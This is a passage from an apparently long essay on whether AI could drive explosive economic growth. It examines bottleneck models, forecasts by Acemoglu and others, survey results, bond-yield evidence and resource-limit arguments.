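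Thorstad supports his claim about intelligence by citing a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each case, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvement. That linearity depends partly on the scale used to measure improvement. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Whether an explosion occurs depends on how much research speeds up as performance improves. Cunningham and colleagues' condition gives the same result whether capabilities are measured on a linear or an exponential scale.

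Thorstad's strongest argument is his reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who proposed that increases in intelligence always bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. As an example, Chalmers said that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that one case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, cannot show that the relationship will hold through many rounds of improvement. He makes a similar objection to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose model has intelligence doubling in 7.5 months and becoming infinite after 18. Bostrom describes several ways early AI could improve quickly, such as learning from larger collections of text, but Thorstad sees no reason to expect those improvements to continue long enough.

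The same objection applies to the estimates of $r$, which come from a period when people did nearly all the research. But the evidence now covers more than one example. Between 2019 and 2026, the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell about 700-fold, or between nine and ten doublings in efficiency. The tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe would take about nine more doublings. Projecting it means extending the record by about its own length, but with machines replacing the researchers and no growth in computing power. Central estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of one, so Thorstad's claim that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial is too strong for an acceleration of this size. His doubts about growth over many more orders of magnitude remain unanswered.

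## Would tasks that cannot be automated hold back the whole economy?

Even if AI research accelerated, the rest of the economy might not. People need houses, meals and medical care, and much of the work of providing them has little to do with software. Economists call a task a weak link, or a bottleneck, if production cannot do without it. The slowest of these tasks could limit how fast the whole economy grows, however good machines became at everything else.

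### From string quartets to AI

The economist William Baumol worked out the basic argument in the 1960s. Performing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes as it did in his lifetime, while a factory worker now produces many times more than one did then. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or few people would become musicians, so concerts get more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Schooling and hospital care get more expensive for the same reason, and people can't easily do without them. This is Baumol's cost disease, which slows growth in Nordhaus's example of information and handicrafts (section 4).

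In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the argument to AI, which they regard as the latest stage in more than 200 years of automation. Charles Jones (2025) later said in a talk that growth is limited by work that is essential but hard to improve, not by the work an economy already does well.

Their model contains many tasks, all of them necessary. When machines take over one task, workers move to the others, so each remaining task gets more labour. Suppose machine work is practically free and the share of tasks left to people falls by $x$ per cent a year. Output per person then grows at the rate

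$$g \approx \frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If $\sigma$ is 0.3 and $x$ is 1.7%, growth is 2.4% a year. Steady automation therefore produces steady growth. For explosive growth of 30% a year by this route, machines would have to take over 21% of the remaining human tasks every year, about twelve times as many. Aghion and his co-authors also found that growth could explode if AI automated all tasks in both production and research.

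### What free software would be worth

The size of the bottleneck effect depends on how much people now spend on whatever becomes free. Suppose output $Y$ requires software $S$ and everything else $X$, with an elasticity of substitution of one half. The production formula is then

$$\frac{1}{Y} = \frac{a}{S} + \frac{b}{X}$$

In a competitive market, the first term's share of the total equals software's share of spending, $s$. If software becomes free and unlimited, that term disappears and the total shrinks to $(1-s)$ of its old value. Output therefore rises to

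$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y} = \frac{1}{1-s}$$

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so infinite software would make the country about 2% richer. Similarly, Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. Yet nobody is 100 million times as productive, partly because people still have to decide what to calculate.

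The simple formula holds only at an elasticity of one half. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general version:

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

| Share that becomes free | Output at $\sigma = 0.3$ | Output at $\sigma = 0.5$ | Output at $\sigma = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
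| One third (cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The last row shows how much depends on a number that is hard to measure.

For the second row, Jones and Tonetti assume that half of all labour income goes to cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Jones is more pessimistic in his essay of the same year in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, where output rises by only 19% even if AI replaces half of all inputs, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2.

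The formula holds all other inputs constant, so these figures leave out what displaced workers would produce in other jobs. If everyone who did cognitive work moved to the remaining human jobs, and did them as well as the people already there, labour in those jobs would double. At an elasticity of 0.3, output would then rise by about 48% instead of 19%. Spread over a decade, that would be an extra 4% a year, which is a very large boom but not explosive growth.

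The 2% for software also covers only what software does now. AI software that drove lorries or examined patients would take over tasks that account for a much larger share of spending.

The evidence for a low elasticity is fairly good for existing technology. If computers could easily replace other inputs, their share of income should have grown as they got cheaper. Jones and Tonetti find that it rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. (Nordhaus found a rising share for information capital, but he included software and research, and measured the value of the stock rather than the income from it.) Jones and Tonetti also cite estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour from 0.3 to 0.7, lower than most of those Nordhaus considered. They treat these as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to cheap machines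 by automating more tasks.

### How much of past growth came from automation?

Erdil and Besiroglu complained in 2023 that people who predict bottlenecks rarely calculate how much growth the bottlenecks would still allow. Jones and Tonetti do calculate it. The figures below come from version 0.4 of their paper, dated 29 March 2026, unless another version is named.

In their model, people and machines can replace each other completely within a task, but one task cannot easily replace another:

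$$Y = Z\left(\int_0^1 Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}, \qquad Y_i = k_i K_i + \ell_i L_i$$

$K_i$ and $L_i$ are the capital and labour that firms use for task $i$, $k_i$ and $\ell_i$ are their productivities at it, and $Z$ covers all other sources of productivity. Firms use whichever is cheaper, so they switch from workers to machines when the two cost the same. The switch itself therefore saves nothing, and the gain comes afterwards, as machines improve faster than people. If machines' productivity grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers', then 20 years after the switch the machine does the task at about half the cost of a worker.

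Growth in total factor productivity then has two parts:

$$\text{growth} = \text{gains from people and other sources} + \text{capital's share} \times \text{machines' lead}$$

For American private business between 1950 and 2023, the numbers are roughly $1.2 = -0.1 + 0.35 \times 3.6$. Nearly all the growth comes from machines improving faster than people.

No statistical office records how productive people and machines are at each task, so Jones and Tonetti have to infer the two parts. They assume that the tasks machines take over at any time use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks that stay with people. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Chess and arithmetic take people a lot of time because they are hard for them, while walking and seeing are easy for people but hard for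 machines. If the assumption is right, automation frees a lot of labour for other tasks, and less of the observed growth has to come from people getting better at their work.

They also need to measure how quickly firms automated tasks in the past, and they call this their "heroic measurement". They used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that compiles reports from online sources, instead of employing research assistants to search the literature. The tool first listed the essential tasks in each sector, 100 of them for motor vehicles, and then estimated how far firms had automated each one in different decades. For private business, the automated share was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. That means firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

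The estimated automated share of 81% depends on which tasks were listed. The instructions allowed only tasks that people already did in 1950, and many newer tasks, such as repairing computers, still need people. Jones and Tonetti treat new tasks as new ways of doing old ones. If that is wrong, the true share could be well below 81%.

They then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast since 1950 but firms had never used them for additional tasks. At least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared, or 1.0 of the 1.2 percentage points a year. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023, compared with the actual 42%. Further improvements in the machines would then have hardly raised productivity.

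| Assumption | Share of growth lost |
|---|---|
| Elasticity of 0.1 | 57% |
| Elasticity of 0.3 | 87% |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 134% |
| Elasticity of 0.3, automation half as fast as ChatGPT estimated | no figure given |

A loss of more than 100% means productivity would have fallen. With automation half as fast, machines' lead over people shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and most of the explanation for past growth disappears. The 87% therefore depends heavily on a language model's estimate, and Jones and Tonetti have not yet repeated that estimate often enough to know its margin of error. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's contribution at around half.

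If the finding holds, AI that only improves what computers already do will add little to growth. Growth will depend mainly on how many new tasks AI can take over, and how quickly.

### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Output funds research, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, which raises output again. They set the returns to research at one third, close to the 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu used. They run one simulation that continues the historical trends of American business and another in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

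| | History continues | Whole economy like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining human tasks automated each year at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth of income per person at the start, in 2020 | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero | growth very slowly approaches 19% | income becomes infinite around 2060 |

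In the first simulation, income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be without acceleration. The second starts with growth at about twice America's long-run rate, so its date depends on an extreme assumption and is not a forecast.

Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the strength of the feedback:

$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5\% + x/(1-\sigma)}{3\%}$$

The 0.5% is how much they assume people improve each year, and the 3% is growth in total output, including the effect of a rising population. Growth explodes if $\Phi$ is above one. $\Phi$ is about 2 in the computer case and just under one if history continues. On this formula, automating 1.75% of the remaining tasks a year instead of 1.7% would raise $\Phi$ above one, and so would a slightly higher elasticity. The data cannot show whether $\Phi$ is above or below one for the actual economy.

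That hardly matters for this century, though. With an elasticity of 0.5, $\Phi$ is about 1.3. The blow-up formula from section 2, with $b = \Phi - 1$ and growth starting at 2%, then gives infinite income in about 170 years. In the computer case, the same formula gives 23 years, but the full simulation takes about 40 because the last human tasks must be automated first. According to the paper's subtitle, weak links "tame" the growth explosion, but if machines can eventually do every task, weak links only delay it in both simulations.

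The individual figures are clearly provisional, although Jones and Tonetti's broad conclusion has stayed the same. In the abstract of the January version, they estimated that machines improve at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people. They lowered this to at least 3 points in March. In a talk on 1 May 2026, Jones showed growth of 13% in 2040 for the computer case, up from nearly 10% in the March version.

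### A singularity within six years

The 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which a singularity arrives within six years (section 5), makes many of the same assumptions. In their model too, research gets harder and is funded out of economic output. The main difference is that they divide research into sectors, and advances in each help the others.

One feedback loop is technological. Better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips help people develop software. Two such fields can sustain an explosion together even if neither could alone. Suppose the returns to research are 0.6 in each field. If a 1% improvement adds 1% to research effort only in its own field, it leads to a further improvement of 0.6%, and the process dies out. If each field also helps the other as much as itself, a 1% improvement in both adds 2% to the research effort in each. The next improvement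 is then 1.2%, and progress accelerates.

The other loop is the economic one from section 2, in which part of any extra output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

The simulation assumes that machines already do all software research, so the six years do not give a calendar date. The 5% automation it assumes in other sectors is a modest requirement by Jones and Tonetti's standards, because people still do most of the work there when growth takes off.

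Davidson and his colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. In Jones and Tonetti's model, too, a task limits growth only while a person has to do it.

### Why the two results differ

Much of the gap comes from how quickly machines are assumed to take over tasks. Even in Jones and Tonetti's computer case, machines start by taking over 4% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, the number of human tasks would halve in about 17 years. Davidson and his colleagues, by contrast, study an economy in which machines have already taken over an entire branch of research.

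Jones and Tonetti's model also cannot represent AI improving itself. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that the model has a single stock of ideas that raises the productivity of all machines together, so it does not distinguish an idea for better AI from an idea for a better tractor. He adds that inventors have a strong incentive to work on whatever is holding production back, but the model does not let them direct ideas at particular tasks. He also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers whose number grows with investment, because slowly improving human labour is the main drag on growth in the model. These are reasonable criticisms, but Coey has no model of his own, and he concedes that proposing extensions is far easier than building them.

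The elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks matters only while people do some of the essential work. If it is low, a shortage of human labour severely limits output. Once machines can do every essential task, making more machines raises output in proportion. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor's blog post on a talk by Jones, centres its criticism on this point. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 and attributes almost all of the disagreement with Jones to when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. The blogger expects this around 2030, whereas Jones's slower simulation implies the 2040s or later.

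In the 2026 survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly AI will improve. Faster AI progress would therefore not settle the argument by itself.

### More code, few more releases

Programming is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because AI has probably changed it more than any other job. In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported on a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads had not risen to match.

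Suppose a release takes fixed amounts of coding and other work, such as deciding what to build, testing and fixing it, and AI speeds up only the coding. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and releases rise by 30%, coding must have taken up about 36% of the work. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56%. This calculation assumes that both figures apply to the same developers, which is doubtful given the wording "up to", and that all the extra code is useful.

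The study fits the weak-link argument well. The flat downloads suggest a further bottleneck outside software firms, since users have limited time and attention for new programs. But releases measure output imperfectly, because a release may contain more or better features than before, and firms write much of their software only for their own use.

Gains that are small at first can also grow suddenly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. When AI can do several neighbouring steps, a firm can let it run through them as a chain without a person in between. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 35% of the time, and someone has to check the work. At 99% per step, the chain succeeds 90% of the time. A modest improvement in AI can therefore remove many bottlenecks at once, so the 30%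 is a poor guide to what better systems will do.

Similarly, a job can survive when part of it is automated. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because machines would soon read scans. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and Jones notes that they also earn more. Reading scans is only part of their work, and making it cheaper has made the rest more valuable.

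### Physical work and the last weak link

The tasks that seem safest from automation are mostly physical or personal. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. They think people are likely to do such work for at least several more decades. Jones warns against expecting quick results, citing self-driving cars. People still drive most cars more than 20 years after driverless cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

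*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* forecasts that machines will outperform people by about 2030 at every one of these tasks that growth requires. It argues that learning software is no longer the main obstacle for robots, and that the remaining problems are ordinary ones of hardware, computing power and data. It cites METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and research on robot dexterity. METR's measurements mostly cover software, so extending them to plumbing or nursing is a guess. A robot that can tie a shoelace in a laboratory may also be too slow, expensive or unreliable to employ. The case for physical bottlenecks is therefore strong for the next few years but weaker over longer periods, because nobody has shown that any of this work is beyond machines in principle.

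If machines could never do some essential tasks, long-run growth would be drastically lower. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which machines can never do the last 3% of tasks. Growth speeds up for decades, then falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at those tasks. If past trends continue, this path is indistinguishable for the next 75 years from one on which machines eventually do everything and growth explodes.

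This result holds only if the tasks left to people are essential to growth. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth cannot do without, from supplementary work, which is valuable but does not hold back anything else. In his model, computers can do all economically valuable work if they have enough computing power. As computing power grows, the economy automates all bottleneck work, though people may keep some supplementary work. Growth then depends on how fast computing power expands. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

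Restrepo's distinction weakens one part of Jones and Tonetti's argument. Their list of lasting human tasks includes professional sport. People may always prefer to watch human athletes, but an economy can build power stations and microchips without them. Because Jones and Tonetti assume that every task is essential, a permanent preference for human footballers would eventually bring growth in their model down to 0.5% a year. But Restrepo's conclusion depends on machines being able to do all the necessary work, which Jones and Tonetti doubt will happen soon.

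Full automation would still leave bottlenecks that are not tasks. Conversable Economist points out that AI cannot create more land or natural resources, and even *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* predicts that limits on energy will restrain growth once human labour no longer does.

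## How much growth do economists expect from AI?

Most economists who have estimated the effect expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year to growth over the next decade. The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel prize-winning economist at MIT, who calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

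### Acemoglu's four numbers

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first circulated in 2024) starts from Hulten's theorem, which implies that if a task makes up 1% of the economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by about 0.1%. A forecaster therefore needs to know only what share of the economy's costs AI will affect and what percentage of those costs it will save.

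Acemoglu splits each of these into two parts. Tasks that AI could speed up considerably account for 19.9% of output. A study of computer vision in American firms found that using AI would pay in only 23% of the tasks it could do. Where firms do use it, Acemoglu expects it to save 27% of labour costs, the average of a 40% gain for analysts and a 14% gain for customer service staff. Labour makes up 57% of the cost of these tasks. The gain over ten years is then

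$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.57 \approx 0.007$$

The first two numbers imply that AI will do useful work in about 4.6% of the economy, and the last two imply that it will cut costs there by about 15%.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula but read the evidence differently.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 times |
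| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 times |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.5 times |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | none |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 times |

Aghion and Bunel estimate a gain of 0.68 percentage points a year. Their changes together multiply the gain almost tenfold, though no single change is enormous. The largest change, the 60%, is also the most doubtful. It comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, not the tasks people do in them, and it measures a share of tasks, which they assume is close to the share of output. The 50% assumes that computing costs fall by 22% a year for a decade. The 40% includes an experiment in which programmers gained 56%, which Acemoglu had left out because the task was too narrow. With the lowest and highest values Aghion and Bunel consider plausible, the estimate ranges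 from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

They also tried a simpler method, assuming that AI will raise productivity growth as much as earlier technologies did. Annual labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points when electricity spread through European industry in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points during the American computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. In both cases the boost ended after the technology had spread.

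Other forecasts fall in the same range. An OECD paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, adds estimates of how quickly firms will adopt AI and how industries depend on one another, and forecasts 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of total factor productivity growth. The economist Jonathan Haskel bases his forecast on investment in software and other intangible assets. His talk abstract on the MS2Discovery site gives up to 1 percentage point of extra labour productivity growth a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

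### Which inputs are out of date?

Acemoglu's 23% has held up worst. It is the share of AI-exposed work that would have been profitable to automate at the costs of the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will not get cheaper. In the study it comes from, the share rises to about 80% within ten years if costs halve every year. The computation needed to match an older model has recently fallen even faster (section 5), although firms also have to pay for fitting AI into their work and checking its results.

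The estimates of exposure and cost savings describe AI models from around 2023. Later systems can do more, and technical workers report larger gains from them (section 5). But the speedup on one task can be larger than the gain in finished products, as the study of code and software releases found. Newer data do not always produce a high forecast, either. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework with more recent evidence on exposure and savings. Karger and colleagues report its result as a gain of 1.5% by 2035, or about 0.15 points a year.

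*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives a much higher figure. It measured how much more consultants, data analysts and managers achieved with newer models and extended the trend for ten years. It then multiplied 19.9% by a projected productivity gain of 175.1% and by 57% to get growth of 20% over the decade. This result is too high because the calculation leaves out the share of tasks where AI is profitable and uses a productivity gain where the formula needs a cost saving. A worker who produces 175% more needs 64% less time for the same output, so the saving cannot exceed 64% of labour costs. Correcting this reduces growth over the decade to about 7%. If AI is profitable in only half of the exposed tasks, growth is 3.6%, roughly half of Aghion and Bunel's estimate.

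### What the formula leaves out

This formula cannot predict explosive growth, whatever the inputs. Even if every task were exposed to AI, using AI were profitable in all of them and labour costs fell to zero, it would give a gain of 57%, or 4.6% a year for a decade. Hulten's theorem is also meant for small changes, so it is a poor guide to an economy in which machines do most of the work.

The formula measures savings on things people already do. A drug for a disease that nobody can treat today does not make an existing task cheaper, so the formula does not count its value. The formula also leaves out automated research, which drives explosive growth in the models in section 2. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls this the paper's biggest problem, because Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but excludes the most important ones.

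Aghion and Bunel accept that their own estimate has the same gap. They argue that automating production raises output once, while automating the search for ideas could raise the growth rate permanently. A single gain of 6.8% is still 6.8% after fifty years, whereas an extra half a percentage point of growth a year compounds to 28%. They do not estimate the effect on the growth rate, partly because laboratories still have to test the materials and proteins that AI proposes. They also say their estimate might be too high, because a few large companies control the data and computing power that AI needs and could keep out new competitors.

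Acemoglu's result is therefore weak evidence against a singularity. It shows that doing today's tasks more cheaply would not produce one, which few proponents dispute.

### What do economists say when asked directly?

Surveys don't require choosing a formula, because respondents can take every effect into account. In the largest recent survey, Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of American economic growth in 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average.

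Economists also gave forecasts for three scenarios of AI progress. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, while matching their current cost and reliability. On average, they gave this scenario a 14% chance.

| Group | Median growth, 2025–29 | Median growth, 2045–49 | 2045–49 if AI progress is rapid | Chance of growth above 10% in 2045–49 | The same if AI progress is rapid |
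|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

The last two columns show the average probability that respondents gave, not the share who expect such growth. The survey's top band starts at 10% a year, only a third of the rate that counts as explosive, so the chance of explosive growth must be lower still.

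Even AI experts who assume rapid progress expect growth of about 5%, a little above the 4.1% that the United States averaged between 1951 and 1973. Economists' most common reason for expecting so little growth was that earlier technologies, such as electricity and the personal computer, took decades to spread. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. These reasons apply more to 2030 than to 2050, when machines with the abilities described in the rapid scenario would have been available for twenty years.

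Erdil and Besiroglu, by contrast, consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not once AI can do most or all human tasks. Their forecast covers fifty more years than the economists' does, and an economy where machines do all the work differs greatly from one where they do most of it. But these differences don't easily explain such a wide gap. In the rapid scenario, the economists typically gave growth only a 10% chance of exceeding 7%.

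Only 147 of the 4,866 experts Karger and his co-authors contacted finished the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group the researchers had chosen for its prominence, and the economists who took part were younger and had published less in leading journals than those invited. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences in experience and region, which had small to moderate effects on the growth forecasts. They could not correct for a greater interest in AI among people willing to spend a working day on the questions.

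### Do interest rates show that investors expect an explosion?

Investors have money at stake, so their behaviour might reveal more than a survey. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Lenders can then demand a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. The usual formula is

$$r \approx \rho + \theta g$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is people's impatience, $g$ is the growth they expect in their consumption, and $\theta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as they get richer. If $\theta = 1$, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% raises $r$ by 28 percentage points.

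Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this to AI in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which they developed into *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They added that fear of extinction should have the same effect, because people who doubt they will be alive to spend their savings also save less. Real interest rates for 30- to 50-year terms were low when they wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that period or markets were badly wrong.

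The test is good at detecting confident expectations but poor at detecting a small probability of a jump in growth. Suppose investors think growth will be 2% for twenty years and may then jump to 30% for ten. With $\theta = 1$, the 30-year real rate changes as follows.

| Probability of the jump | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points |
| 100% | 9.3 points |

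Yields on long-term American government bonds are far too low for investors to be counting on a growth explosion, but a 10% chance of one would be hard to separate from everything else that moves interest rates. A bond's price is an average over possible futures, so if the bond would lose nearly all its value to investors in an explosion and keep it otherwise, a 10% chance lowers the price by only about 9%, spread over thirty years. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among Federal Reserve policymakers about how AI affects rates. One of those policymakers, Stephen Miran, argued in 2025 that tariffs and other fiscal measures were pushing rates down strongly.

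Changes in yields when news about AI arrives may therefore be more informative than their level. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The July 2026 version reports that yields fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Real yields, measured with inflation-protected bonds, also fell.

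The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. On the simplest reading of the formula, these releases led investors to expect slower growth, or to think extinction or extreme abundance less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, if the releases affected only expected consumption growth, the average release lowered it by 0.049 points a year.

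The statistical evidence is fairly strong but not conclusive. If releases had no effect and their dates within each year were random, a movement this large would occur about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% of the time in a window of 30 trading days on either side. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell after releases of closed models, which only their developer can run, but rose after releases of open models, which anyone can download.

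### Why bond yields may mislead

Yields could fall even if investors expect AI to speed up growth. The formula treats everyone as one average person, but the gains from AI may go mainly to people who own shares. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. By contrast, his earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), assumed that a household's share of machine labour would depend on its wealth when AI arrives, and found one-year interest rates of 10 to 16% before then. An observer cannot tell which way yields should move without knowing who will gain from AI.

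Another explanation, according to The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that faster growth makes American government bonds safer because it raises tax revenue much more than spending. The post estimates that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would lower yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully priced it in, though its notes give 1.01 points for the same case. By the first figure, about 0.013 points of extra growth would be enough to explain the 0.09-point fall it reports around 17 releases. Andrews and Farboodi find that yields do not rise when a release disappoints, which neither this explanation nor Maresca's newer model directly accounts for. They suggest that even the disappointing releases may have been good news about AI in the longer run.

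Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the test itself because economic growth "is not really one thing". This matters when growth brings new products, which Acemoglu's formula also leaves out. People who expect to be rich have little reason to save if they expect only to own more of the same things, but they have a very good reason if they expect a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2045.

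Markets may also be wrong. An investor who foresees explosive growth can bet on it by borrowing at today's long-term rates, but the bet pays off only when other investors change their minds, which may take many years. By then the investor may be so rich that the winnings hardly matter, or may be dead if the fear of extinction was justified. Even investors who are sure that rates are wrong therefore have little incentive to make the trades that would correct them.

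## Do energy and materials set a ceiling on growth?

Ecological critics think that even growth of 2% or 3% a year cannot last, because production uses energy and materials, and the Earth can supply only so much of either. A singularity is impossible if these limits are close, but if they are far away, growth could speed up enormously before reaching them.

### The Limits to Growth

Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote *The Limits to Growth* (1972) for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems. They began with the arithmetic of exponential growth. At the mining rate of the time, known chromium reserves would have lasted 420 years. If consumption grew by 2.6% a year, they would have lasted 95 years, and reserves five times as large would have lasted only 154. At 30% annual growth, the figures would have been about 18 and 24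 years.

The book's main tool was World3, a computer model in which population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources affect one another. In the model, as the best deposits run out, industry has to put more of its machinery into mining and drilling. Less remains for farms, schools, hospitals and new factories, so output falls and population eventually falls too. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Herrington, 2021) describes four of the model's scenarios.

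| Scenario | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical trends continue | Collapse as resources run short |
| Double resources | The same, with twice the non-renewable resources | Collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | Double resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | The rising cost of technology causes a decline but no collapse |
| Stabilised world | The same technology, smaller families and a deliberate limit on industrial output | Population and welfare level off |

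In the model used in *The Limits to Growth*, doubling the resources does not prevent collapse, because a larger economy also pollutes more. The book said that growth would stop at some point before 2100, not that resources would run out by 1990, as critics have often claimed.

Turner (2008) compared the scenarios with data for 1970–2000 and found a good match with business as usual. Herrington used a later version of the model and ten variables, including the ecological footprint and human welfare, and found the closest matches with the double resources and comprehensive technology scenarios. Growth stops within about a decade of her study in both, but only double resources ends in collapse. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel 2023) suggests that differences in method may explain why the two comparisons disagree.

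These matches are weak evidence that growth is about to stop. The scenarios differ most after the turning point, which had not arrived when the researchers made their comparisons. Herrington found that even the worst-fitting scenario, the stabilised world, was rarely far from the data. She also scaled some series to equal the model's values in 1990, which makes a close fit easier. As with logistic curves, it is hard to estimate the ceiling using data from the period of growth.

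### Prices and substitutes

Economists such as Carl Kaysen and Robert Solow objected that World3 has no prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so mining companies look for more, scrap dealers recycle more, and manufacturers use less or switch to another material. Julian Simon, the best-known defender of this view, bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich in 1980 that five metals would be cheaper in ten years, after adjusting for inflation. Simon won, although Ehrlich would have won in many other decades.

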